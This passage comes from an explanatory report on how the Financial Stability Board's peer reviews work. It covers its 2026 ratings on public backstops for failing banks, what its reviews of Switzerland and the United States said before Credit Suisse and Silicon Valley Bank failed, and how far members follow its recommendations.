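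The FSB's own headline in its *Press Releases* list was that the report "assesses jurisdictions", although under the Handbook the reviews don't conduct assessments either. The verb alone is weak evidence, because the FSB uses it loosely. In its list of reports, the FSB also wrote that the reviews of Spain and the Netherlands assessed those countries' efforts on cyber resilience.

Most likely, the members agreed to make an exception. They were free to do so because the FSB calls the Handbook a set of guidelines and the Plenary has the final say on every report. The FSB was also reviewing how it monitors reforms, which may have made members more willing to experiment. Alternatively, they may have thought the ban covered only the kind of grade that the IMF and World Bank give, or they may have revised the rule without drawing attention to it.

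The ratings changed how the press covered the review. Realtid led with the failing mark for the EU's fund, and Jabarpos.id's headline put Indonesia on a "red list". Wood's (2026) *Q&A*, a trade-press interview with the FSB's John Schindler, introduced the subject with the "failing grade" of China and the EU. A finding about fewer than half of 19 jurisdictions would have given an Indonesian editor much less to report.

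The FSB has named laggards before, as when its 2019 review of bank resolution planning identified the jurisdictions that had no planning framework. But readers had to look up which jurisdictions these were, and the finding concerned only the missing framework. An overall rating is much easier to quote and much harder for a government to explain away.

### Why did the members approve such a harsh report?

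Ten of the 19 entries are in the bottom two groups. One of those ten is the banking union, which includes five FSB members and the EU itself, so 15 of the 25 member jurisdictions received or share a bad rating. If all 15 had objected, the report could hardly have had a clear majority. They did not block it, and the chair of the review came from one of them.

This is good evidence that members don't always protect one another and that reviewers don't always protect their own side. But this report may have been easier to approve than it looks, for several reasons.

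Many Plenary members are central bankers and regulators, who can't pass laws. The ratings were mostly about laws and funds that didn't exist yet, so these members could blame their parliaments or finance ministries. Some may even have welcomed the pressure. An official from Madrid or Frankfurt who wants the €68 billion credit line might be glad of a bad rating that makes Italy's delay look worse. Realtid's article includes the explanation that Italy is to blame, but doesn't attribute it to the FSB.

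A poor rating is also easier to publish when other jurisdictions share it. A government with the same rating as Australia, Switzerland and the whole banking union has little risk of being ostracized. Reviewers can also easily check whether a backstop exists in law, which leaves a delegation little to dispute.

None of this would make it easier to approve a finding that one country's supervisors had ignored repeated warnings about one bank. The officials at fault would be in the room, no other country would share the criticism, and the evidence would be confidential. So the 2026 report shows that the FSB can be blunt about missing laws, but it is much weaker evidence that the FSB would be as blunt about a member's conduct.

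The FSB was gentler in its press release on the 2024 review of Switzerland, writing that "additional steps can be taken" to strengthen the rules for banks that are too big to fail.

### Do countries ever disagree in public?

Amar Ujala reported that Argentina's central bank rejected its rating, arguing that Argentine banks hold more capital than the international average and meet the liquidity standards.

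The rating could be right even if both claims are true. The reviewers examined whether public money would be available if a failing bank ran out of its own, and a well-capitalised banking system can lack such an arrangement. Dünya made a similar point about the other end of the scale, writing that the rating covers one mechanism for funding a crisis, not the general soundness of a country's banks. Argentina lacks this backstop, though it may need one less urgently if its banks are as strong as the central bank claims.

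Argentina's objection reached readers through the press. Under the Handbook, it could also have appeared in the report, but it isn't clear how often countries use that right. The press may suit them better because a central bank can talk to journalists at length, while comments in an FSB report must be concise and appear next to the reviewers' evidence.

A lack of printed objections wouldn't prove much. A country might stay silent because the review was fair, or because the committee had already changed the sentences the country disliked.

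### Are country reports gentler than thematic ones?

The FSB has covered crypto-assets in both kinds of review, which allows a rough comparison. In its thematic review, the FSB (2025) found that members had made progress in regulating crypto-asset markets but that regulation of global stablecoins was "lagging". (Stablecoins are crypto-assets meant to keep a steady value, usually against a currency such as the dollar.) In its list of reports, the FSB summarizes the finding as "gaps and inconsistencies remain". According to A&O Shearman, the reviewers found only limited alignment with the FSB's framework even in places that had finished their rules.

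Ten months earlier, the FSB had published its country review of France on the same subject. The summary of that review in the list contains no criticism and states that the French authorities "have made significant progress in monitoring, regulating and supervising crypto-asset markets".

France may have been ahead of most of the membership, in which case both summaries are accurate. But other country reviews have a similar tone. In its summary for Brazil, the FSB says the country "has largely addressed" the recommendations of an earlier peer review on investment funds. In the press release on its 2017 review of Argentina, which Mondo Visione reposted, the FSB found "some progress" on both topics and praised "commendable improvements" in the country's economic data.

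Country reports are likely to be gentler than thematic ones. The country under review is the only one being discussed, its delegation is at the meeting, and it speaks first. In a thematic review, the criticism falls on many members at once, so each delegation has less reason to dispute the wording.

However, the opening praise isn't strong evidence of leniency, because under the Handbook every report should include a section on recent accomplishments. The summaries are also milder than the reports themselves. The FSB's one-sentence summary for Spain says that the review "recommends further steps" on cyber risks. It doesn't mention that crisis playbooks were apparently missing, which is a much more worrying finding. The recommendations are the best place to start for anyone who wants to know what the reviewers thought.

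### How firmly do the reviewers word their recommendations?

The verb in an FSB recommendation makes a big difference to how easily others can check whether a country followed it. If the FSB tells a country to pass a law, anyone can check later whether it did, but a country that only has to consider passing one can give it little thought, decide against it, and still report that it has followed the recommendation.

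Several trade sites have reposted the FSB's press releases on older thematic reviews, including riskcompliance.biz's *FSB publishes Second Thematic Peer Review on Resolution Regimes*, Credit Connect's *FSB publishes peer review on out-of-court corporate debt workouts*, and Finadium for the reviews of resolution planning and money market funds. Together with the newer reviews, they give these examples:

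| Year | Subject | What the FSB asked members to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Legal powers for bank resolution | "Introduce missing powers" |
| 2019 | Planning for bank resolution | "take further steps"; those without a framework "should report to the FSB by June 2020" |
| 2022 | Out-of-court debt workouts | reduce barriers for smaller firms "where necessary" |
| 2024 | Money market funds | "adopt tools"; "consider whether" existing tools need adjusting |
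| 2025 | Crypto-assets | "prioritise full and consistent implementation" |
| 2025 | Cyber resilience in Spain and the Netherlands | among other things, consider analysing firms' contracts with technology suppliers |
| 2026 | Emergency public funding | identify the available money in advance and establish a clear legal basis for it |

The wording hasn't become steadily firmer or softer over time. The most direct example, "Introduce missing powers", is also the oldest. In that review, the FSB reported that only nine jurisdictions had explicit legal powers to make banks remove obstacles to their orderly resolution, for example by simplifying their structure before they got into trouble.

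The same gap came up again in 2019. The FSB asked members to "take further steps" on planning and listed the power over banks as one of several such steps. This is noticeably softer than the 2016 wording, although members had had three more years to act.

In the same 2019 review, the FSB set the only firm deadline in the table. It was quite easy to meet, because jurisdictions without a planning framework had to report what they had done "or planned" to do, so a country could have met it by sending a plan. Still, the country would have had to write to the FSB by a particular date and admit that it had no framework, which is more than most of the other recommendations required.

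The 2022 review is one of the milder ones. It covered out-of-court workouts, in which a troubled company and its creditors agree on new terms. The FSB asked members to reduce barriers that kept small and medium-sized firms from using workouts, but only "where necessary", and it left each member to judge what was necessary. Tomoko Amaya of Japan's financial regulator, who chaired the review team, said there was "no one-size-fits-all approach".

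In the money market fund review, the FSB used both kinds of wording. It said that members without tools to deal with the funds' weaknesses should "adopt tools", taking its 2021 proposals into account, while members that already had such tools needed only to "consider whether" to adjust them. This makes some sense, since it is easier to see that a country has no rule than to judge whether its rule is too weak.

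A soft verb can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than diplomacy. Reviewers who have each spent six or eight weeks on a subject may not know whether a country's liquidity requirement should be higher. In that case "consider" is the more candid word, because writing "raise the requirement" would overstate what they know. But a reader can't tell this caution from a compromise in the committee, because both produce the same wording.

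A review's subject seems to explain its wording better than its date does. The firmly worded examples from 2016, 2019 and 2026 all concern bank resolution, for which the FSB has its own detailed standard. The reviewers could compare each country with an agreed text and point to what was missing. For debt workouts, according to Amaya, no single model suited everyone, so the team had much less to hold members to.

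But the table covers only eight reviews, and they were not chosen at random. The FSB's list of peer review documents had 63 entries in June 2026, although some of those are terms of reference, not reports. Most of the wording comes from press releases and news reports, which are shorter than the recommendations and could be firmer or softer than them.

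## Did the reviews warn of the bank failures of 2023?

Frank wording is of little use if a review examines the wrong things. Two bank failures in March 2023 allow a rough test of whether FSB reviews do. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in the United States, and UBS took over its rival Credit Suisse in a rescue that the Swiss government arranged. The FSB had reviewed both countries about a decade earlier.

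### What did the FSB tell Switzerland in 2012?

The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2012) followed up on the IMF and World Bank's FSAP of 2006–07. It covered bank regulation, bank supervision, insurance and pensions, so the supervision of banks like Credit Suisse was within its scope.

In 2006, UBS and Credit Suisse together had assets of more than seven times Switzerland's annual economic output. Two years later UBS needed a public rescue, and the government responded with rules for banks that were too big to fail. The reviewers praised the rules warmly, partly because their capital requirements went beyond the international minimum. But they wrote that good governance inside the big banks and a supervisor with enough resources to watch them intensively were "at least as important".

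That supervisor is the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). The reviewers thought it had made good progress in hiring but needed more staff and expertise. They noted that it still couldn't fine banks, although the FSAP had recommended giving it that power, and wrote only that progress "would be desirable".

The reviewers were more specific about auditors. FINMA left much of its checking to outside audit firms, and the reviewers were concerned about the firms' independence. They advised FINMA to choose a firm other than the one that audited the bank's accounts, pay it directly, and bill the bank for it.

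The Swiss government announced all this under the title *Financial Stability Board appreciates Swiss financial market regulation*, though its notice also mentioned the extensive use of external auditors.

### How much had changed by the time Credit Suisse failed?

The FSB published its second review, the *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024), in February 2024, about eleven months after the takeover. It examined the too-big-to-fail rules for the largest banks, including their supervision. Comparing the two reviews shows what had happened to the earlier advice:

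| Weakness | Advice in 2012 | Position by the end of 2023 | Advice in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINMA's resources | keep increasing them | 63 people worked on the two largest banks, up from 53 in 2018 | increase them |
| Outside auditors | FINMA should choose and pay them | each bank still chose and paid its own | consider having FINMA hire and pay them |
| FINMA's own inspections | do more of them | about 20 a year at each of the two largest banks | no separate recommendation |
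| Fines | progress "would be desirable" | still no power to fine | no request for fines, but a power to publish enforcement proceedings and rules that make it easier to act against individual managers |

FINMA had more staff and carried out more inspections, so the Swiss authorities had not ignored the first review, or had at least moved in the same direction. But the 63 people included specialists and enforcement and resolution staff. Only the equivalent of 18.5 full-time staff directly supervised two banks whose combined size was around 185% of Swiss economic output.

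The problem with auditors had hardly changed since 2012. The firm that examined a bank for FINMA, the Swiss regulator, could still be the firm that audited the bank's accounts. The FSB explained in 2024 that auditors may hesitate to tell FINMA about major weaknesses when the bank is paying them. Yet its advice was weaker than before. In 2012 it said FINMA "should" choose and pay the firms, but in 2024 it said FINMA should revise how it used them, "including by considering" paying them directly.

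In 2012 the reviewers also advised Switzerland to limit the rebates in its new rules, which let a big bank hold less loss-absorbing capital if it made itself easier to wind down. By 2022 both big banks qualified for the maximum rebate. On the FSB's figures, that was worth about 3.6% of risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are), or roughly a quarter of what the banks had to hold to cover losses after a failure. The rebate probably didn't bring Credit Suisse down, since the funds it reduced are for use once a bank has failed.

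The bank's ordinary capital and liquidity always exceeded the requirements. Its liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it might lose in a bad month, averaged about 153% in the weeks up to 14 March 2023, above the usual minimum of 100%. It still didn't have enough cash available when customers withdrew their money, so the requirements that had earned Switzerland the most praise in 2012 didn't save it.

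FINMA partly foresaw the trouble, and in 2022 it sent Credit Suisse several written reminders to review its preparations for a crisis. But it had no power to reject or require changes to a bank's recovery plan, which sets out how the bank would restore its finances. Credit Suisse never activated its plan, and FINMA never told it to. The reviewers in 2012 had not listed recovery planning or early intervention among their main concerns.

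### Was the 2012 review a warning?

The FSB's 2012 peer review of Switzerland warned that FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, lacked powers, relied too heavily on auditors whom the banks paid, and needed more people to supervise two enormous banks. Readers could not have learned from it that Credit Suisse would fail.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reached a partly similar view in December 2024. According to INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency professionals, the inquiry blamed years of mismanagement at the bank, criticised FINMA for relaxing capital requirements, and regretted that its supervision hadn't been more effective. The reviewers had called bank governance and effective supervision at least as important as capital.

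However, the inquiry did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. Even with twice the staff, its own auditors and the power to impose fines, FINMA might have failed to change how Credit Suisse was run. The evidence supports the claim that the reviewers found real weaknesses, but it is much weaker on whether fixing them would have saved the bank.

The reviewers were also following up on the FSAP, and FINMA itself had already concluded in 2009 that supervisors relied too much on auditors and lacked adequate sanctions. The FSB didn't discover the problem, but it was useful to have it restated in public with other countries' backing.

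Timing was a bigger failing. The FSB published no country review of Switzerland between January 2012 and Credit Suisse's failure in 2023, while the IMF and World Bank updated their FSAP twice. In the 2019 update, they found that banks' preparations for recovery and resolution still needed work, and that outside auditors carried out about two-thirds of the supervision programme.

Before the takeover, the FSB had chosen the right topic for its second review, the rules for banks that were too big to fail. If the review had taken place two or three years earlier, the reviewers might have pointed out the powers FINMA lacked while it could still have used them.

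### Did the 2024 review change anything in Switzerland?

The FSB made ten recommendations in 2024. Besides those on staff, auditors and managers, it asked Switzerland for:

- a framework for intervening early, before a bank breaches its requirements
- stronger powers over recovery plans
- a legal basis for making big banks change their structure or business practices if these would get in the way of resolution
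- more testing of resolution plans, and published expectations for banks
- clearer criteria for deciding that a bank is no longer viable
- a permanent public backstop for funding a bank in resolution
- better preparation by banks to borrow from central banks, and less stigma when they do

Swiss officials and politicians were already discussing much of this. After the takeover, the Swiss government told its finance department to review the rules by the end of March 2024. The department's list of topics included fines, auditing, senior managers' responsibilities, liquidity and recovery planning. The government had already sent parliament a bill for the backstop. According to Swissinfo, the FSB's comments echoed calls from Swiss politicians and from FINMA itself, and the government had already backed giving FINMA the power to fine. The Swiss financial news site finews wrote that the recommendations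 should please FINMA.

On 10 April 2024, six weeks after the FSB published its review, the Federal Council presented 22 measures. *Swiss Federal Council publishes report on banking stability*, a bulletin from the law firm Homburger, groups them into six fields, including supervision, early intervention, liquidity in a crisis and resolution planning. The measures overlap heavily with the FSB's recommendations.

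This is weak evidence that peer review works, because the failure of Credit Suisse had already set the process going. Six weeks is a short time to design 22 measures, though Swiss officials had known the likely recommendations for longer, because the standards committee discussed the draft in November 2023. The International Business Times reported that the IMF also called for more powers and resources for FINMA. The FSB may still have influenced some details, or made it harder for opponents to dismiss the proposals as a FINMA wish list.

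The auditor recommendation gives the clearest comparison, because the FSB asked for much the same change before and after the failure. The first request had produced little by 2023, when the IMF was still complaining that banks, not FINMA, hired and paid the auditors. By the time the FSB made the second request, the government's review already covered auditing. The collapse seems to have prompted action that the FSB's advice alone could not.

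Even after Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss parliament has not passed all the proposed reforms. In 2024 the FSB asked the Swiss authorities to "take all steps needed" to make the public backstop permanent. The government also supported the proposal, and the collapse had recently shown why it was needed. But the law was still before parliament more than two and a half years later, in October 2026, when the FSB rated countries on emergency funding for failing banks. FINMA's new powers over banks and their managers also depend on parliament, because the Federal Council can only propose them.

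### Could the American review have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problems?

SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

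The FSB's *Peer Review of the United States* (2013) covered insurance, market infrastructure and the oversight of risk to the whole financial system. The first two had almost nothing to do with a bank like SVB.

The first review came a little closer to a warning. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to look for threats to the whole financial system. The reviewers found that its annual reports listed risks without analysing them in detail or ranking them, and that it tended to see each risk from the viewpoint of a single agency. A better council might have warned that rising interest rates would hurt banks with many long-term securities, but it wouldn't have examined how the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, was supervising SVB in particular.

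The review also has an annex on what the US authorities had done about other FSAP recommendations, some of which may have concerned banks, but the reviewers' own chapters did not examine bank supervision as a topic. No later country review of the United States seems to exist, and a thematic review covering two dozen jurisdictions would have had little room for the supervision of one mid-sized bank.

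The Fed has since paid for a much closer look at its bank supervision, which may indicate what a review would have found. In March 2026, ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported that the Fed had hired an outside firm. The firm was Starling Advisory Group, and its first findings came out in September. According to The Tribune, Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. It found that they were reluctant to act unless they were certain they were right, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

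The Ritz Herald reported that supervisors issued 54 formal findings to the bank between 2019 and its failure, and that none dealt with the interest-rate and liquidity risks that destroyed it. An FSB team that asked for the total would have received an impressive number, but it would have needed the confidential file on the bank to see that the findings left out those risks.

A good team might still have noticed the confusion within the Fed about who could make decisions. The problem was long-standing, and experienced supervisors could have learned of it in interviews without seeing any bank's file. The 2013 reviewers had identified a similar problem between agencies, whose responsibilities were fragmented and sometimes overlapped, but nobody had asked them to look for it within the Fed.

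The Fed is now changing its structure and cites the Starling review as the reason. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), it will reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader. This shows how much a supervisor may do in response to an outside review that it ordered itself, though it would be unfair to fault the FSB by comparison, because it had never reviewed the subject.

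### Did the FSB rely on bad evidence about the failure?

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech in Bangkok on 14 October 2026 that the FSB and the Basel Committee had "relied unquestioningly on incomplete reports compiled quickly and shortly after the failure of SVB", according to The Ritz Herald. She wanted them to check data rigorously before basing standards on it. Jarvis (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On Material Risks* that she also urged international regulators to drop "less valuable work".

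Bowman chairs the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, as Starling Insights' *Principles for Regulatory Modernization* (2026) noted, so she has some influence over the work she was criticising. The Ritz Herald's article includes no reply from either body.

Amit Seru, in a column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, compared the Fed's 2023 review with the new one from 2026. The 2023 review put more weight on looser requirements for banks and on the greater burden of proof that supervisors faced before taking tough action, while the 2026 review put more on the Fed's complicated organisation. Both found that supervisors acted far too late. Seru argued that supervisors had a strong incentive to wait, because one who acts and turns out to be wrong may suffer for it personally, while one who waits may find that the problem goes away.

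If looser rules were to blame, international bodies have a case for stricter ones, but if supervisors were too timid, the remedy lies mostly inside the Fed. Bowman has a stake in this disagreement because she commissioned the review that cleared the 2018 loosening of the rules, and she plans further changes to the same rules. Starling's findings may still be right, but they aren't a neutral standard for judging everyone else's.

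The FSB could fairly point out that it had called its October 2023 report on the failures "preliminary". Regulators also couldn't wait three years for a fuller account while other banks might be at risk. But Bowman's complaint would carry more weight if regulators kept treating the early accounts as settled. The FSB's 2026 review of emergency funding was part of the work that followed the 2023 turmoil, according to The Standard. That review was mainly about whether countries have money ready for a failing bank, which doesn't depend much on why SVB's supervisors were slow.

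Her criticism is about international standards, and she did not accuse the peer reviews of missing SVB. But it touches on a weakness the reviews share, because they also rely heavily on the authorities' own accounts.

### Is it fair to expect a warning?

The FSB never promised to predict bank failures. It stated in its 2012 report on Switzerland that a country review doesn't assess "conjunctural vulnerabilities", meaning dangers that arise from current conditions, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. A small team with a questionnaire can't predict when a bank run will start, which is hard even for a supervisor with daily data.

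This is a good defence against the charge that reviewers failed to name Credit Suisse or SVB. It is less good against the charge that they missed weaknesses in supervision, because the FSB says its country reviews cover how effective supervision is as well as whether the rules exist. Supervisors at both banks knew of serious problems and didn't stop them. At Credit Suisse, this was partly because FINMA lacked powers, a gap reviewers can find by reading the law. SVB's supervisors were slow to use their judgement, which is much harder to see from outside.

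On the narrower test, the Swiss review did fairly well, and the American one was neither a success nor a failure because the topic was not on its list. Some of the blame therefore falls on the choice of topics, which the reviewed country helps make. There is no sign that the United States steered the FSB away from its banks. All three topics came from important FSAP recommendations, and in 2013 it was reasonable to ask whether the new council worked.

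Hindsight may also make the Swiss review look better than it was. Reviewers often ask for more resources. In 2012 they wanted more resources for FINMA and doubted whether Switzerland's new pension commission had enough, and in 2013 they suggested more for two new American offices. If reviewers ask for more staff and a bank later fails, their advice will look wise whatever caused the failure. The advice on auditors is better evidence of insight, because the reviewers identified a particular conflict of interest and proposed a way to remove it.

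Both cases were also chosen because a bank failed, so they can't show how often reviews help. If another country fixed problems at its bank supervisor after a peer review and its banks survived 2023 as a result, no parliament would have held an inquiry into why they survived. The two cases are evidence that a review can identify a real weakness years before a disaster without preventing it, and that a major country can go a decade without an FSB country review of its bank supervision.

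## Are the recommendations followed?

The two Swiss reviews let an outsider trace what happened to each recommendation over twelve years. Few other members have such a public record, although the FSB asks all of them to report back.

### What happens after a report comes out?

Under the FSB's Handbook, a country sends the standards committee a short note one to two years after its review, explaining what it has done about the recommendations. For a thematic review, the Secretariat writes the update, based on information from member jurisdictions, standard-setting bodies and others.

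The country can also ask for help, and the Secretariat will look for training or technical assistance from other members. The country can even ask the IMF and World Bank to cover a weak area in its next FSAP, which would examine that area far more thoroughly than the FSB could.

If a country is slow, the standards committee should be ready to propose "exceptional measures" to the Plenary. The Handbook gives three examples, which the FSB would use in steps:

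- a letter from the FSB's chair setting out the Plenary's concerns
- a discussion between the Plenary and the country
- publication of the Plenary's concerns on the FSB's website

None of these would cost a country any money or restrict its banks. It is also unclear how slow a country has to be before they apply. The standards committee is supposed to agree on the timeframe and conditions in advance so that it treats all countries alike, but the Handbook doesn't include them.

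The single note is a weak check on recommendations that need a new law. The note on Switzerland's 2024 review, for example, would have been due by February 2026, when the bill for a public backstop was still before parliament, so the Swiss could truthfully have written that a bill was on its way. The Handbook provides for "ongoing monitoring and reassessments as necessary", but it doesn't require a second note on whether the bill passed. The next country review might be eight years away and on a different topic.

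### Has the FSB ever used these measures?

Neither the Handbook nor the interim report on reform that a group led by Randal Quarles wrote for the FSB in October 2025 gives an example of these steps being used. The interim report covers 15 years of reforms, but the group left its account of how the FSB monitors its members for the next report, so the lack of any mention of a letter to a lagging member is weak evidence that no letter exists. The FSB can also take the first two steps in private, and may have done so several times without outsiders hearing of it.

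The measures are probably rare because some reforms are incomplete in almost every jurisdiction. The FSB asked its members for detailed data on securities financing, in which firms lend cash or securities to each other against collateral. According to the interim report, one jurisdiction complied fully, 14 complied partly and nine did not comply. If the Plenary wrote to one of those nine, it would have to explain why it hadn't written to the other eight, and only one member could raise the subject without having fallen short itself.

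The FSB does name laggards by other means. The Quarles group listed gaps or delays in the latest Basel III rules in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, the European Union, India, Mexico, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. This comes close to the last step on the Handbook's list, but nobody had to propose a measure against a particular member.

### What do the unpublished notes hide?

The FSB has to publish the review, but the Handbook doesn't require it to publish the follow-up note. Outsiders therefore can't see whether a country sent a note, whether it accepted, rejected or forgot about a recommendation, or whether the standards committee believed its account.

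This hardly matters for a recommendation to pass a law. But the reviewers told Spain's authorities to share more intelligence on cyber threats with firms, and only the authorities and the firms know whether this happens. The notes would be most useful for showing what supervisors do in practice, because outsiders have few other sources on that.

One argument for keeping the notes private is that a central bank might admit to its peers that the finance ministry is blocking a reform, but would be unlikely to write that in a public document. The FSB could publish a table showing which recommendations the country has carried out and keep the explanations confidential. It has already published follow-up reports on two thematic reviews, so it can't object to publication in principle.

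### What happened after the thematic reviews?

One of those follow-ups concerned the reporting of over-the-counter derivatives trades. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 wanted firms to report these trades to central databases, called trade repositories, so that the authorities could see who was exposed to whom. In some countries, laws such as secrecy rules hindered this. The FSB reviewed trade reporting in 2015, and in November 2018 it published a separate report on what members had done about the legal barriers.

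That was unusually open of the FSB, although it came three years after the review instead of one or two. The Quarles group's interim report cites the follow-up but doesn't count the countries that removed a barrier. It does report that jurisdictions with the vast majority of derivatives trading had comprehensive reporting rules, but that the number of members with such rules had not risen in five years. Legal barriers still kept authorities from sharing the data properly, especially across borders.

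Members didn't necessarily ignore the 2015 review. Some may have changed their laws before 2018, and a rule that stops a bank from reporting a trade is different from one that stops two regulators from exchanging data. But a regulator who wants to see a bank's exposures in several countries still can't rely on getting complete data.

The interim report also has later evidence on the subjects of several other thematic reviews:

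| Peer review | Problem | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, reliance on credit ratings | rules that make firms rely mechanically on rating agencies | by 2022, 22 jurisdictions reported that they had finished; Brazil and Türkiye had not |
| 2016, oversight of non-bank finance | gaps in data | members agreed in 2017 to carry out the recommendations; most of the wider FSB policies were still incomplete in 2025 |
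| 2016 and 2019, bank resolution | missing powers, weak plans for funding | the findings were "largely relevant" in 2025 |
| 2019, Legal Entity Identifier | limited use of the code outside some markets | 2.8 million active codes in July 2025, but some jurisdictions had made little progress |

The credit ratings review has the best result. The FSB asked jurisdictions to explain what they were doing about the peer review's recommendations, so the figure of 22 is linked more closely to a review than most figures on reform are. But the countries reported that figure themselves. The FSB had also issued principles on the subject in 2010 and a roadmap in 2012, so countries already had reasons to act before the review finished in 2014.

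The most worrying result is in bank resolution. Reviewers in 2016 and 2019 found that countries had made less progress on funding than on other parts of resolution. IMF and World Bank teams also found funding gaps in several countries as early as 2018. But the Quarles group found that the FSB had never comprehensively monitored whether members met its funding standard. The FSB first did so in the 2026 review of emergency funding, about ten years after the first of these warnings.

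The FSB's annual monitoring could not have filled the gap. The FSB's standard for resolution has 12 parts, called Key Attributes, and for banks the monitoring leaves out seven of them, including funding. A country can have a sound legal framework for handling a failing bank and still not know where the cash would come from. These omissions may explain why the FSB's 2025 resolution report was fairly positive. According to PostTrade 360's *fsb rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*, the FSB wrote that foundational frameworks were "now mostly in place".

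### Do second country reviews show what happened to the first?

They could, since the standard questionnaire asks about earlier recommendations and the second team should at least receive an answer. Whether readers learn it depends largely on whether the two reviews cover the same subject:

| Country | First review | Second review | What became of the earlier advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2012: supervision of banks, among other topics | 2024: rules for the largest banks, including their supervision | partly followed |
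| Brazil | 2017: derivatives, among other topics | 2024 | "largely addressed" on investment funds, according to the FSB |
| United Kingdom | 2013: risk to the whole system, supervision of firms, central counterparties | 2021: pay at financial firms | the second review was on a different subject |

Switzerland followed some of the recommendations, and Brazil apparently followed most of them. Neither case is a good guide to the other members, because Switzerland had just lost a major bank and the judgment on Brazil comes from the FSB's one-sentence summary. The phrase "largely addressed" in that summary could also mean that Brazil had done the easy things and left the hardest one.

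Second reviews, such as Britain's, were not designed to follow up on the first. The standards committee picks topics based on current gaps, which is a sensible use of a small team's time. But a country can therefore have two full reviews without anyone publishing whether it followed the first one's recommendations.

### What did the Quarles group find in 2025?

The Quarles group asked how far members had carried out the G20 reforms in general, whether or not a peer review had recommended them. It did no new monitoring and relied on existing reports, so some of its figures date from 2022 or earlier. Its main findings in the interim report were:

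| Reform area | What members had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III | adopted a significant number of the 2010 rules, often late | the 2017 rules were due in January 2023; the UK planned to apply the last of them from 2027 and the US had no timetable |
| Loss-absorbing capacity at the largest banks | all home and key host jurisdictions except Brazil had issued the requirement | no major gap among these banks |
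| Bank resolution | about 80% of the largest banks had signed up to terms that stop counterparties from ending contracts at once | several jurisdictions could not make firms change their structure |
| Pay | banks were ahead of other firms | insurers and asset managers lagged |
| Money market funds | all but five jurisdictions had liquidity rules based on the 2012 recommendations | only seven had introduced or adjusted tools under the 2021 proposals by early 2024 |
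| Securitisation (turning loans into securities) | all but six had adopted the rules on incentives | Türkiye and the US had not adopted the revised capital rules |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | comprehensive rules in the main markets | only one more member had adopted a framework for central clearing or platform trading in five years |
| Crypto-assets | most had some rules or plans | few had finished rules for global stablecoins |

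Quarles concluded that members had made much progress but saw a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". The group found that adoption was highest for reforms from just after the 2008 crisis, and suggested that the memory of the crisis had motivated governments. The pandemic may also have distracted regulators.

Part of this pattern exists because members have had much less time to adopt newer reforms. What they did about money market funds in the 12 years after 2012 can't fairly be compared with what they did in the two or three years after 2021. The derivatives figures are better evidence of a slowdown, because those reforms are old and the last few members have still made hardly any progress.

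Countries reported many of the most impressive numbers themselves. By 2022, every jurisdiction said it had set up a framework for overseeing risk to the whole financial system. Earlier FSB country reviews and IMF and World Bank assessments had indicated that some of these frameworks might need significant further work to be effective. The Quarles group noted that it had not looked into the claims further.

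The G20 wanted supervisors to have enough resources, independence and powers to step in early. By 2022, 22 jurisdictions reported that they had achieved this, and only China and Russia said they hadn't finished. The 22 included Switzerland and the United States, where Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank failed a year later. But the FSB's 2024 review found Switzerland lacking in both resources and early intervention.

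Peer reviews can at least correct members' optimistic forecasts of their own progress. In a January 2024 survey, 62% of FSB members expected their crypto-asset rules to match the FSB's framework by 2025, and 60% expected the same for stablecoins. The 2025 peer review found that members were much further behind than this, especially on stablecoins. The survey asked about plans, so members weren't necessarily being dishonest.

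### Why do reforms stall?

The FSB announced in March 2026 that the next phase of the Quarles review would examine the causes of the slowdown and look for better ways to promote reform. The group's report of 14 October 2026 attributed the slowdown mostly to national conditions and partly to the FSB itself. According to Portfolio, it found that the FSB had sometimes made its recommendations harder to apply or more contentious than necessary.

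The interim report gives some support to both explanations. Some countries said they had no plans for the full set of resolution powers because these didn't suit their institutions, such as publicly owned banks, or would cost too much. On securities financing, some members said the costs exceeded the benefits in their small markets. Others worried that adopting the rules on minimum haircuts would put their own firms at a disadvantage, because several jurisdictions had delayed the rules for years. In that last case, each jurisdiction's delay gives others a reason to delay, and better drafting in Basel wouldn't help much.

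Countries' own explanations deserve some caution, however. A small market is a good reason for Indonesia not to build an expensive reporting system, but a government that had lost interest would give the same reason.

The group's membership may also have mattered. Quarles is a former chair of the FSB, and the members supporting him came from the Saudi central bank, the German financial regulator, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Japan. Ryozo Himino, the member from the Bank of Japan, chaired the standards committee. They knew the system well, but they were judging members they worked with and a process that one of them managed. They had little reason to exaggerate their criticism of the FSB's own methods, which makes it more credible.

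According to Portfolio, the group's main proposal is that the FSB should normally start with high-level principles when a new risk emerges, and write detailed requirements only as it understands the risk better. This would probably help countries with unusual legal systems, and it would avoid detailed rules for markets that nobody understands yet.

The proposal would also make peer reviews harder, because reviewers would have to judge whether a country had followed a principle that it may apply in its own way. The group itself wrote in the interim report that the FSB's 2025 recommendations on borrowing by non-bank firms left countries so much discretion that monitoring them would be "particularly challenging". If the FSB adopts the proposal, more countries may be able to claim that they comply, and outsiders will find it harder to check those claims.

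### Will peer reviews change?

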